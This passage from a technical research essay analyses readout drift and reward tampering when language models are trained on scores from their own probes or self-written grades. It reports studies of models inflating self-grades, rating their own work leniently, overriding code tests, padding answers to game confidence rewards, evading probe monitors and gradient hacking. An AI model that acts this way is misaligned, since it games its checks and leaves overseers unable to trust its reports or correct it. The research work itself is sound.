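Claim 3 also depends on its assumptions. The state-based assumption is fairly easy to satisfy here. If the current network scores every answer being considered, each score depends on the answer and not on which readout will be used later. The privacy assumption is harder to satisfy, and whether it holds depends on how one draws the diagram.

If the weights are the reward function's parameters Θ, then Θ also produces the next answers. This adds an arrow from Θ to the state of the world, which the privacy condition rules out. The optimizer then has an incentive to influence Θ, because it improves the answers by changing the weights. Claim 3 no longer applies, and its conclusion is false in this diagram.

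One could instead draw the readout as a separate variable that the weights affect. The readout then has no effect on the answers, so privacy holds, and under the behaviour term there is no path from the next readout to the present objective. Claim 3 still holds, but the weights are a common cause of the answers and the readout. Optimizing for better answers may therefore also change the readout, and the claim doesn't limit how much.

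A third description treats the probe's w and b as a fixed reward function and the rest of the network as the predictive model whose belief states the reward function scores. This is the arrangement in Claim 9, under which a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. The claim also requires privacy, meaning that the predictive model may affect the world only through the agent's actions. A language model can meet this condition if its answers count as the actions, but not if the weight updates do, as in the comparison with a TI-ignoring agent, because the updated network writes the next answers.

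Even where Claim 9 holds, the network can still change. Under Claim 9, designers can learn to interpret the belief states, but this is no longer assured if anything besides the agent changes the predictive model. Training on a live readout changes that model at every update.

### A readout whose meaning reverses

The drift could be serious. Everitt and colleagues describe a reversed encoding, in which further training could turn (0.9, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9) for the same belief.

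Let state 1 be "this answer is true" and state 2 "this answer is false", and suppose the readout takes the first number as the reward. At first, an answer scores 0.9 if the model assigns a 90 per cent probability to its being true, and 0.1 if the model assigns a 90 per cent probability to its being false. After the encoding reverses, the same answers score 0.1 and 0.9. The model contains the same information as before and the readout's formula hasn't changed, but training now rewards the answers that the model rates as probably false.

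If the model believes 80 per cent of the answers, the average score falls from 0.74 to 0.26 when the encoding reverses, which a developer would probably notice. Further training would then bring the average back up towards 0.9 by teaching the model to give false answers, and the recovery would look like success. If the model believed only half of the answers, the average would stay at 0.50 after the reversal, and the developer would see no drop.

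A gradual reversal could be harder to detect under GRPO. Suppose the score of believed answers falls gradually from 0.9 to 0.1 while the score of disbelieved ones rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the updates would keep their usual strength until the two scores crossed, and then reverse direction.

A readout seems more likely to gradually stop tracking anything than to reverse completely. A reversed direction would have a cosine of −1, but the cosines from Nabi and from the study of preference training described earlier are both positive, at about 0.45 and 0.97. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the network still contained the information they had been reading. The experiments used small models, but Dingeto cites concurrent work that reports the same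 drift in models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

### Recalibrating the readout or changing the objective

If the drift is a side effect, developers can measure it and correct for it. They could set aside some answers with known labels and score them again every few hundred updates. A rise in the average score would reveal inflation, which does little harm under GRPO if it is uniform. A change in how well the scores separate true answers from false ones matters more, because it affects which answers training favours.

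It would also help to know how much of the drift comes from the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares the reward functions that result from an AI system's behaviour with their "natural" evolution, meaning how they would change if the system did nothing. An optimizer that does nothing leaves the weights unchanged, so by that standard all drift would be unnatural. A more useful baseline might be a second run that shuffles the scores among the answers in each group. Its updates would still contain sampling noise but would no longer favour good answers, so any extra drift in the real run would reflect what the scores reward. This comparison can't show whether the drift is sought, since b·c can produce a steady trend under the behaviour term alone. Developers can settle that by checking in the code whether derivatives pass through the score.

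A probe might also drift less if it reads an earlier layer, provided the information it needs is already there. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal features with sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. About 28 per cent of the active features had changed by the end of training. The largest shift in any one feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, but 0.060 at layer 27. The autoencoders left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so these figures may leave out a good deal of movement.

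Recalibration can work well when the information survives the drift. Dingeto collected paired activations from before and after the drift and fitted an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift) between them. This needed no labels and restored the probe's performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Dingeto concludes that anyone who monitors a model with probes during training needs an explicit recalibration procedure. If the probe is used as a reward, the map would also restore the probe's original mistakes, so developers may still want some fresh labels.

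In the first version of the one-weight example, training on the behaviour term alone stalls at s = 0.4, where the chance of A is 60 per cent. If the developers then reset B's score to 0.4, A again scores higher than B and training continues to s = 0.8, where the chance of A is 69 per cent. After four resets, the chance of A reaches 88 per cent.

Resets fail in the second version under the full gradient. The optimizer keeps lowering s, and the model still ends up giving only B, because the readout term depends on how fast B's score changes with the weight, and resetting the score doesn't change that rate. In a real network, refitting the probe would change the direction w, but the next update would start pushing the activations along the new direction.

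Drift that training directly optimizes for may also destroy the information that recalibration relies on. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. The model predicted text as well as before, but even freshly fitted probes lost accuracy, so no recalibration map could have restored the lost information. That objective wasn't a reward score, so the result is only suggestive evidence about live readouts.

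The remedy for sought drift is therefore to change the objective. The smallest change is to stop derivatives from passing through the score, which removes the readout term and leaves only unsought drift. Scoring with a frozen copy removes the drift as well. Developers who want to keep the gradient can add a target from outside the network. Dingeto trained small linear predictors alongside a language model, with the combined loss

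L_LM(θ) + w · L_φ(h(θ), y),

where L_LM is the usual text-prediction loss, w is here a weighting and not the probe's direction, and L_φ measures how badly the predictors, with parameters φ, recover known labels y from the activations h. In a model with 160 million parameters, freshly fitted probes then ranked a positive example above a negative one at least 95 per cent of the time for sets of 8 and 64 target words, compared with 77 to 80 per cent without the extra loss.

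This kind of target can also fail. With 512 target words, most of them rare, the first version of the predictors got a low loss by always predicting that the word was absent, and a fresh probe could read nothing from the network. Giving the rare cases more weight fixed the problem. For a truth probe, the labels would have to come from statements that somebody had checked, so developers would still have to do part of the work they hoped to avoid by reading the reward from the network.

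## The view that agent and optimizer cannot be told apart

This view holds that "the agent tampered" and "training produced tampering" describe the same event, because the optimizer made the agent. If a trained model writes "10 out of 10" under every summary, it does so because those words earned reward earlier in training, and the updates then made them more likely. The two views discussed so far instead treat the agent and the optimizer as separate, so that one could tamper without the other.

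### One update, two descriptions

Kenton and colleagues partly support this view. They count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, and they add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. If a diagram omits a real decision, their method instead labels the variables that depend directly on it as decisions. So if a diagram of training omitted the weights, the method would label the answers and the live readout as decisions, and the tampering would seem to come from the model rather than the optimizer.

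Some definitions of agency do not depend on how the system came about. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) interprets a finished machine's internal states, where possible, as those of a system solving a decision problem with hidden information. Under this approach, a trained policy could count as an agent in its own right.

The mathematics of self-grading gives the view stronger support. Suppose a model writes an answer y and then a grade g between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward. The model samples the grade as text, just as it samples the answer. Once the grade is on the page, its value no longer depends on the weights, so the gradient consists of the behaviour term alone:

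∇J = E[g · ∇log π_θ(y, g)].

The probability of the pair is the probability of the answer times the probability of the grade given that answer, which splits the gradient in two:

∇J = E[g · ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[g · ∇log π_θ(g | y)].

Now write r_θ(y) for the average grade that the model gives to answer y. Averaging over the possible grades gives

∇J = E[r_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇r_θ(y)],

which is the two-term formula for a live readout. If the grade counts as part of the agent's action, the whole update reinforces behaviour. If it counts as a measurement of the action, the second term inflates the readout. The weights move in the same direction either way.

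This also means that treating the score as a plain number does not prevent grade inflation. It removes the readout term for a live probe, but the optimizer can still inflate a written grade through the behaviour term. To stop that, developers would also have to leave the words of the grade out of the update.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting study this arrangement in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026). They first give a formal condition under which manipulating the reward is always the best policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on what the agent observes. One action, available in every state, always has an expected reward of 1, while actions that affect the observations only by doing the task have an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.

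An agent that always manipulates earns 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor, and no policy can earn more. An agent that does the task once earns at most r_task for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) from then on, so its total is at least 1 − r_task lower. If r_task is 0.2, each step spent on the task lowers the agent's return from that step on by at least 0.8.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. It resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box when the agent is certain that the box exists. It describes the best policy, not the one a training algorithm will find. It implies that a self-grading model will give itself high grades, but not that its answers will be bad, because a good summary graded 1 gets the same reward as gibberish graded 1.

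Africa and Ting then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" was a ROUGE score, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run used REINFORCE for 500 rounds over 100 examples.

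The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was the external score. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was the reward. The updates in Honest and Selfgrade covered both the answer and the grade.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy:

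| Task | Inflation when the grade is the reward | Inflation when the reward ignores the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

Grades on the arithmetic task were also inflated when the grade was the reward, and little or not at all when it was not. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the sums right while inflating its grades. The first term of the gradient may explain this, because it favours answers that the model tends to grade highly, which teaches the task as long as the grades distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Once every grade is 1, all answers get the same reward and the updates no longer favour the right ones.

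The most informative comparison in the experiment is between the two self-grading conditions. Tying the reward to the grade added about 0.37 to the inflation on summaries. Some of that increase probably comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades, because the measure combines the two. Without that link, inflation was still 0.55, which is harder to interpret. Africa and Ting call it overconfidence, but even a good summary seldom shares most of its wording with the reference, so a model could grade a decent summary fairly and still seem to inflate. They also tested only two fairly small models and a very simple form of manipulation.

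These results do not require a model that plans. Suppose a model gives grades of 0.5 and 1 equally often, whatever the answer. The average reward is 0.75, so a grade of 1 is 0.25 above average and a grade of 0.5 is 0.25 below. Every update then makes the higher grade more likely, even if the model has no information about what the grade is for. Africa and Ting used the same grading prompt whether or not the grade set the reward, so the model could not have determined from the prompt which condition it was in. The difference between the conditions must have reached the policy through the weight updates.

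### Lenient grades without a reward for them

A model may also overrate its own work before anyone rewards it for doing so. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* tested ten models on 4,500 samples, including ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks. After the researchers forced a model to click a phishing link, it rated the click as 20 per cent less risky than when it judged the same action in isolation.

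*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) examined when this happens by keeping the action fixed and changing only how it appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written a piece of code typically changed its ratings by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The ratings became much more lenient when the code appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the effect was usually strongest when the model had actually just written it.

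In one test, models fixed software bugs and then rated their fixes. When a fix was presented in a fresh conversation as something the user had supplied, the models rated a working fix above a failing one about 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when the model rated its fix in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The models were more lenient in these last two cases, mainly towards fixes that failed. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the files.

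Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing something acts as a commitment that biases a model's later judgement of it, though they leave the mechanism to future work. They point out that the result looks like collusion between an AI system and its monitor, but arises in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. Such a failure is therefore not decisive evidence of scheming.

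The same caution applies to self-grading. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model wrote an answer and then graded it, the kind of setup in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias. That bias could explain some of the inflation in the Honest condition. A developer who finds that a trained model grades itself generously needs to know how generously it graded itself before training.

### Scoring both policies with both readouts

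Even if one process produced both the answers and the scores, developers can separately measure how each changed if they have a copy of the network from before training. They ask the old and new networks the same questions, then score both sets of answers with both the old readout and the new one.

In the one-weight example, training with the full gradient raised the average live score from 0.50 to 0.70. The four averages are:

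| | Old readout | New readout |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| New policy | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The old readout scores the new policy 0.07 higher than the old policy, because the model now gives the good output A more often. The new readout scores the old policy 0.40 higher than the old readout did, and this increase is readout drift, since the old policy's answers have not changed.

The new readout also rates the new policy 0.20 below the old one. By the end of training, it scores the bad output B at 1.20 and A at 0.60, so the old policy, which gives B half the time, scores higher than the new one, which gives B only 17 per cent of the time. This reversal isn't visible in the average live score, which only rises in this run.

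How the total rise of 0.20 divides between the policy and the readout depends on which is changed first. If the policy is changed first, it accounts for 0.07 and the readout for 0.13. If the readout is changed first, it accounts for 0.40 and the policy for −0.20. Economists meet the same ambiguity when they break down a wage gap between two groups. Averaging the two divisions would assign the policy −0.07, which is misleading here because the policy improved. It is more useful to report all four numbers and judge the policy by whichever readout the developers have better reason to trust.

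The test also distinguishes the run with a frozen readout from the run on the behaviour term alone, although both ended with an average live score of 0.60. The old readout scores the final policy at 0.60 in the frozen run but only 0.52 in the other. With the behaviour term alone, the old policy scores 0.50 under the old readout and 0.60 under the new one, so the test detects the readout's drift even though no update was aimed at producing it.

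Earlier work on models that grade their own answers made some of these measurements. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reported the model's ability to follow instructions separately from its ability to judge answers, and found that both improved over rounds of training. A change in the grader can therefore be an improvement. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model also judged its own judgements. After the first round, it preferred the judgement with the higher score nearly every time, and the grades, tracked on a fixed set of validation prompts, shifted towards the maximum of 5.

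When the readout is a written grade, a model's bias towards its own work could distort the four averages. Suppose training left answer quality and grading strictness unchanged, but each model adds 0.1 when it grades its own answers. Each policy might then score 0.6 with its own grader and 0.5 with the other one. The new policy would seem worse than the old one when judged by the old grader. Khullar and colleagues found that this bias is relatively easy to avoid by moving the work to a new conversation before asking for a rating. Developers could do that for all four averages, but the result would no longer be exactly the score the model received in training.

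The rise of 0.07 under the old readout counts as a real improvement only because A is known to be the good output, which the table does not show. With a real probe, the new policy might have learned to exploit the old readout's mistakes, and only outside labels could rule that out.

The table also can't show whether the policy intended anything. Suppose the model had found the file with the readout's settings and edited it so that B scored 1.20, while ordinary training raised the chance of A to 83 per cent. All four averages would be the same as before. Developers would need the system's logs, or experiments on the policy itself, to distinguish the two cases.

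### When a rise in reward belongs to the agent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives one set of criteria for intention. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

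Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same kind of directed path in a diagram as an instrumental goal. But an incentive concerns whether control over something would benefit an optimal policy, while an intention concerns why an agent chose the policy it has. Intention also depends on belief, since an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence.

Researchers can seldom inspect a network's beliefs, so the paper also proposes a behavioural test of guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally sits at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on such levels kept running to the end even when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin could not by itself explain its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

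This example counts against the view that agent and optimizer cannot be told apart. Both agents were trained in a game whose goal is to collect the coin, and both learned to collect it, at least on the levels they trained on, but only one of them was trying to get the coin. So we can't tell what a policy is trying to do just from knowing what the optimizer selected for.

One could apply the test to a self-grading model in two ways. The first is to guarantee the reward during training by giving every answer a reward of 1, whatever grade the model writes. The expected update is then zero and the inflation should not appear, so the training process responds to the guarantee. The second is to tell a model that has already learned to inflate its grades that it will get full marks whatever grade it writes. If it still writes "10 out of 10", the high grade looks like a habit left over from training.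 If it starts to grade accurately, it may have been writing high grades to get the reward. The training history could be the same in both cases.

The second result would be suggestive at best, because a model can react to a guarantee for unrelated reasons. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to give the user that knowledge. It seems more likely that the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. Almost any system that adapts can also count as having intentions under the test, and Ward and colleagues consider it most appropriate for systems that behave much like rational maximizers.

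Some tampering would clearly come from the agent rather than the optimizer. Africa and Ting warn that a model that knows enough about its situation might inflate its grades even when those grades do not set its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it. Rewarding high grades would not explain that behaviour. Their experiment was not designed to detect it.

### Policies that influence their own updates

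Gradient hacking, in which a policy shapes its own training, is the hardest case to classify. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes the usual picture, in which an agent inside a larger network makes the network's output worse whenever the agent's own goal is not met. Gradient descent would then serve the agent's goal as it optimizes for the developers' objective. The post argues that this framing contains some confusions.

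Kenton and colleagues' method does not handle this kind of influence well. They consider two decision-makers whose choices affect each other's utility. The first can influence its own utility by using its decision rule to change the second's. Their assumptions rule out such strategies, and the method fails to recognize the first decision-maker as an agent. They leave open which agents would learn these strategies. If the policy is the first decision-maker and the optimizer is the second, the policy's behaviour affects the update, and the update affects how the policy fares later.

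*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (Conjecture, 2023) makes a strong case for the claim in its title. It argues that gradient descent adjusts every weight that contributes to a loss at the same time, including the weights that make up the would-be hacker. Gradient descent doesn't take future losses into account, so a network cannot prevent an update by performing worse afterwards. It also gives no credit for past performance, so a good result now doesn't protect the network from later updates. Gradient descent would weaken any part of the network that raised the loss, along with that part's connections to the rest.

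Conjecture lists some gaps in this protection, such as limits on the size of updates and points where the software blocks derivatives. Developers create one of those points when they treat a live score as a plain number, though they know where it is and can watch it. The argument also covers only supervised learning, where the model's outputs do not affect its later training data. In reinforcement learning, the model's answers are used in the next update, and a self-grading model also assigns their reward.

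## Whether freezing the reward computation solves the problem

Developers who reward a model with its own truth probe have four main ways to limit readout drift. They can block the gradient through the score, score with a frozen copy of the network, score with a copy that slowly follows the trained network, or periodically refit the probe on fresh labels.

| Remedy | Effect on the readout term | Drift that remains |
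|---|---|---|
| Block the gradient | removes it | the readout still moves as a side effect of each update |
| Frozen copy | removes it | none |
| Slowly updated copy | removes it | the live readout's drift, with a delay |
| Refitting on fresh labels | leaves it in place, unless the developers also block the gradient | whatever builds up between refits |

All four leave the behaviour term in place, so the policy can still find answers that the readout overrates.

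In the one-weight example, a slowly updated copy either leaves the weight where the live readout does or makes it swing back and forth, rather than giving a result between the live and frozen readouts. The good output A scores 0.6, and the bad output B now scores 0.4 plus half the copy's weight. Suppose the developers train on the behaviour term and overwrite the copy with the trained weight at regular intervals. If the first interval takes the weight from 0 to 0.5, later ones bring it back to 0.4, where the live readout also stalls, with A appearing 60 per cent of the time. If the intervals are about twice as long, the first takes the weight to 1. The new copy then puts B ahead by 0.3, and the second interval drives the weight down to about −0.5. The swings grow until the chance of A alternates between roughly 20 and 90 per cent.

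### The same choice in value learning

Researchers who train value functions have faced a similar choice since the 1990s. A value function V_θ(s) predicts the total future reward from state s. Training compares this prediction with a target, which is the next reward r plus the discounted prediction for the next state s′. The gap between them is

δ = r + γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s).

The same weights compute the prediction and part of the target, so the gradient of ½δ² has two parts:

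δ · (γ∇V_θ(s′) − ∇V_θ(s)).

Residual-gradient methods differentiate through both the target and the prediction, while semi-gradient methods treat the target as a constant. Suppose the network predicts a value of 1 for state X and 5 for state Y, which always follows X, with no reward in between and no discounting. A semi-gradient method raises X's value towards 5. A residual-gradient method also lowers Y's value, and the two may meet at 3 even if 5 was right for Y. The semi-gradient resembles training on the behaviour term alone. The residual gradient resembles the full gradient, which can also reduce a gap by changing the standard.

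In 1995 Leemon Baird gave a small example in which a semi-gradient method's predictions grow without limit. He proposed residual gradients as a remedy because they descend a fixed objective, though they can learn slowly. Many deep reinforcement learning methods kept the semi-gradient and stabilized it with a target network, a copy of the value network that supplies the targets and stays fixed for many updates at a time. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing system, popularized the technique.

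This history is a reason not to rely on a blocked gradient for stability, since Baird's diverging method blocks one too. It is weaker evidence for using slowly updated copies. A value network starts with poor predictions, so its target network has to be updated. If the target were permanently frozen, the value network would learn to look only one step further ahead than the copy. A truth probe is usually most accurate when its developers first fit it, so they have less to gain from updating the network it reads. Value learning also uses the observed reward r, which keeps its predictions near reality, and a live readout has nothing equivalent.

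### Rewards from a frozen base model

The main published case for freezing is the work on factual errors by Prasad and colleagues. They used a stronger model with web search to label the factual claims in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google, and then fitted probes to those labels. Two probes monitored the text, one to locate claims and one to flag those that were probably false. When a claim was flagged, the policy maintained, retracted or corrected it in a separate context. Two more probes scored the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by two ratings that the original model gave in text, for legibility and for staying on topic. During the 360 training steps, the reward probes read the activations of the original model as it processed the policy's text.

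The trained policy produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only with the monitoring probes running and the best of 32 candidate interventions chosen for each flagged claim. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 from inserting the interventions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less common, and 13 from the interventions resolving the errors they addressed. The original model, with the same monitoring and its own interventions inserted, already hallucinated about 31 per cent less. Much of the 58 per cent reduction therefore comes from using probes while the model writes rather than as a reward.

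Freezing was a response to the common worry that a model trained against a monitor will learn to evade it. In a companion post, Prasad and colleagues explain that no gradient can flow through probes on a frozen copy, so the policy learns to write text that scores well instead of producing activations that fool the probes. Blocking the gradient through a live readout would have the same effect, but freezing also keeps the readout fixed while the policy changes.

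It is unclear how much freezing the readout contributed, because none of the paper's main ablations compares a frozen readout with a live one. They remove the best-of-32 selection, the inserted interventions or the training itself. In an indirect check with a single random seed, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations after training and used them to choose among 32 interventions. The model corrected and retracted essentially the same shares of errors as when the probes were run on the original model. The relevant representations had apparently changed very little, so a live readout with a blocked gradient might have done about as well in this run.

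*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also found that concept directions moved little under reinforcement learning. It extracted three directions separately from a base model and from two trained versions, one of which could cheat on its coding tasks. Each direction from the trained versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its counterpart in the base model. However, training did not use these directions as a reward, so it put no optimization pressure on them.

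Critics of this kind of training object that a model optimized against an interpretability tool will eventually keep the unwanted behaviour in a form that the tool cannot detect, and the developers will lose a monitor they might have needed later. Prasad and colleagues answer that, in their setting, learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes. They accept that more optimization could change this.

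Another weakness of their evaluation is that the team used the same prompts and tools to label the probes' training data and to count the hallucinations at the end, so an error in the grader could raise both the reward and the measured success. They audited the labels by hand to guard against this. They also ruled out some easy ways to improve the score. The trained policy made about 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so it had not become vaguer, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

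A frozen copy is close to a counterfactual reward function, with "no further training" as the harmless policy. This comparison is an inference from Everitt and colleagues' work on agents. If the optimizer had never updated the weights, the original readout would still be in use, and no actual update can change that. An agent has to infer its counterfactual from how the user makes corrections, whereas developers can load theirs from a file. The frozen copy shares a drawback with the counterfactual reward function. If developers discover in the second week that the probe overrates confident dates, the frozen readout will keep overrating them until somebody replaces it. The inputs also remain unprotected, because the policy writes the text that the frozen network reads.

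### Frozen, live and refitted probes compared

Fel and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. In Libon and colleagues' harmfulness setting, they rewarded a model using a direction in a frozen copy of the initial policy. The direction was the average activation on harmful examples minus the average on harmless ones. At the same level of usefulness, this model was less harmful than models trained with continuously updated probes, and its harmfulness was easier to monitor afterwards. Libon and colleagues pass the gradient through the score in that setting, so part of the advantage may come from blocking the gradient rather than freezing.

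In separate experiments on reward hacking, Fel and colleagues found that letting the gradient flow through the original probe made it a much worse detector, even when the hacking stopped. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect hacking. The original probe stayed largely reliable when the gradient was blocked.

Blocking the gradient worked less well for Wong and colleagues. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it override the tests of its own code. The shift in the probe's score described earlier, which made the same text look less suspicious, averaged 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

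The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed even on the original model's activations. The activations shifted only after cheating had become common. A frozen copy would therefore have prevented the shift but not the initial cheating.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, these worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn, but a frozen readout repeats the same errors throughout training, so its initial accuracy may be a poor predictor of its later accuracy.

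Refitting can correct such errors if the new labels cover them. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, probes that the developers updated continuously, or refitted from scratch after each update, rotated by up to about 90 degrees, while the information about harmfulness remained linearly readable. At 90 degrees, the new direction is orthogonal to the old one, so a developer who skipped the refits could have rewarded something unrelated to harmfulness. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that probes retrained after optimization regained high accuracy.

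How often to refit depends on how fast the network's internal representation changes. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, and penalized it for relying on the direction that encoded the background. When they kept that direction fixed, the network shifted the background information to another direction and continued to use it. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this shift, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85 to 95 per cent. But each refresh also blocked the network's latest way of using the background, which created new pressure to shift the information again.

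With some penalties, once refreshing had closed off this escape, the network stopped representing the background. That would be harmless if nobody wants the classifier to use the background, but a similar loss would be serious for a truth probe, because there would be no information left to refit the probe to. Because the penalty's gradient flows into the representation, the experiment is a closer guide to training on the full gradient than to training on the behaviour term alone.

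### A fixed score that the policy exploited

The clearest result against freezing comes from Zhao and colleagues, who reward a model for self-certainty. They compared a run in which the fixed base model scored each response with one in which the current policy scored its own. Around the hundredth update, the policy with the fixed scorer learned to add a second, already-solved problem to the end of its answer. Its responses became much longer, and its accuracy on the validation problems collapsed. The run in which the policy scored its own responses stayed stable.

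Padding a response with an easy solved problem raises its score because self-certainty is an average over tokens. For example, if 300 tokens of real work average 20 and 300 tokens of padding average 28, the whole response averages 24. The scorer scored this padding too highly from the beginning, so the failure is ordinary reward gaming and involves no drift.

It is less clear why the live scorer did better, since it should also assign high certainty to easy text. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward evolving with the policy. A change to the one-weight example shows how that could help. Suppose the readout starts out wrong, so that the bad output B scores 0.7 + 0.5s while A still scores 0.6. A frozen readout keeps B ahead by 0.1, and training ends with the model producing only B. With a live readout and the behaviour term alone, the shift towards B lowers s, which lowers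 B's score. The two outputs tie at s = −0.2, where A still appears 45 per cent of the time.

In this example, drift weakens whichever preference the training is acting on. That was harmful when the readout ranked the outputs correctly, but it helps when the ranking is wrong. The experiment does not show that this happened to the self-certainty score.

The result may not carry over to probes, because self-certainty depends only on the policy's output probabilities, and the policy samples its answers from those same probabilities. A probe's score depends on hidden activations and is not tied to behaviour in this way, so it can drift without any visible change in the answers.

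The live scorer did not reliably prevent the padding either. In the 7-billion-parameter run that collapsed, the model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and training with the live score made it worse. So the comparison shows that a frozen confidence score can fail in a particular set-up, but not that a live one is safe.

### Later results on confidence rewards

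*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the self-certainty paper, tested four live confidence scores on programming problems: self-certainty, token entropy (how spread out the predictions are), the average log-probability of the response, and the probability gap between the two most likely tokens. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 problems and compared the results with GRPO using real test cases.

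All four scores led to collapse. The changes over about 100 steps were large:

| Measure | Early in training | Later, rewarded by test cases | Later, rewarded by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6 to 36.2 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2 to 5.3 |

With the token-entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6 per cent at step 30, compared with 15.4 per cent at step 100 for the run with test cases. With the self-certainty reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3 per cent by step 200.

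Jin and colleagues also compared the confidence scores of correct and incorrect programs. Training on self-certainty raised both and narrowed the gap between them. The narrower gap does harm under GRPO because less of the remaining difference between responses reflects correctness. An equal rise for every response would have done no harm.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a reward becomes safe by moving with the policy. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier mathematics results, because the conditions differed. The main runs on code started from a model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, and they had no KL penalty, whereas Zhao and colleagues normally used one. It also doesn't show that freezing would have worked better, since none of the four scores was frozen.

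A live confidence score may still be useful for a short first stage. When Jin and colleagues took the self-certainty model from step 50 and trained it for 40 more steps with real test cases, it reached 15.1 per cent, about the same as training with test cases from the start. Starting from step 105, it reached only 12.0 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found a small benefit on mathematics. One pass through the data with self-certainty followed by one with correct answers gave 67.2 per cent on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 64.4 per cent for two passes with correct answers.

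Entropy gives a further test of blocking the gradient, because developers can use it in two ways. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did both, minimizing entropy directly as a loss on the model's own answers and, in a separate method, using negative entropy as a reward. They reported gains from each. Write H_θ(y) for the model's average entropy over the tokens of answer y. The two updates are

loss: −E[∇H_θ(y)]

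reward: −E[H_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)].

The full update has two terms. The readout term makes the model more certain at each point in the text it has already written. The behaviour term makes the model more likely to write text it was already certain about. Blocking the gradient through the reward computation leaves only the behaviour term.

Zhao and colleagues saw a collapse when they directly optimized self-certainty, which suggests that the second form is safer, but it still isn't safe when the reward is entropy. Over two passes through the data, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the entropy reward reached about the same peak accuracy as with self-certainty, and its accuracy then steadily declined as its responses grew longer. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on code, the entropy reward made responses shorter. One explanation is that each model drifts towards text it already predicts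 easily, which may be repetition for one and short answers for another.

### Raising an internal score without training

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of robot control, shows how a readout can fail even when the weights never change. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find internal features of Octo-Base, a robot policy, and tested the policy in simulation. The features tracked the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success.

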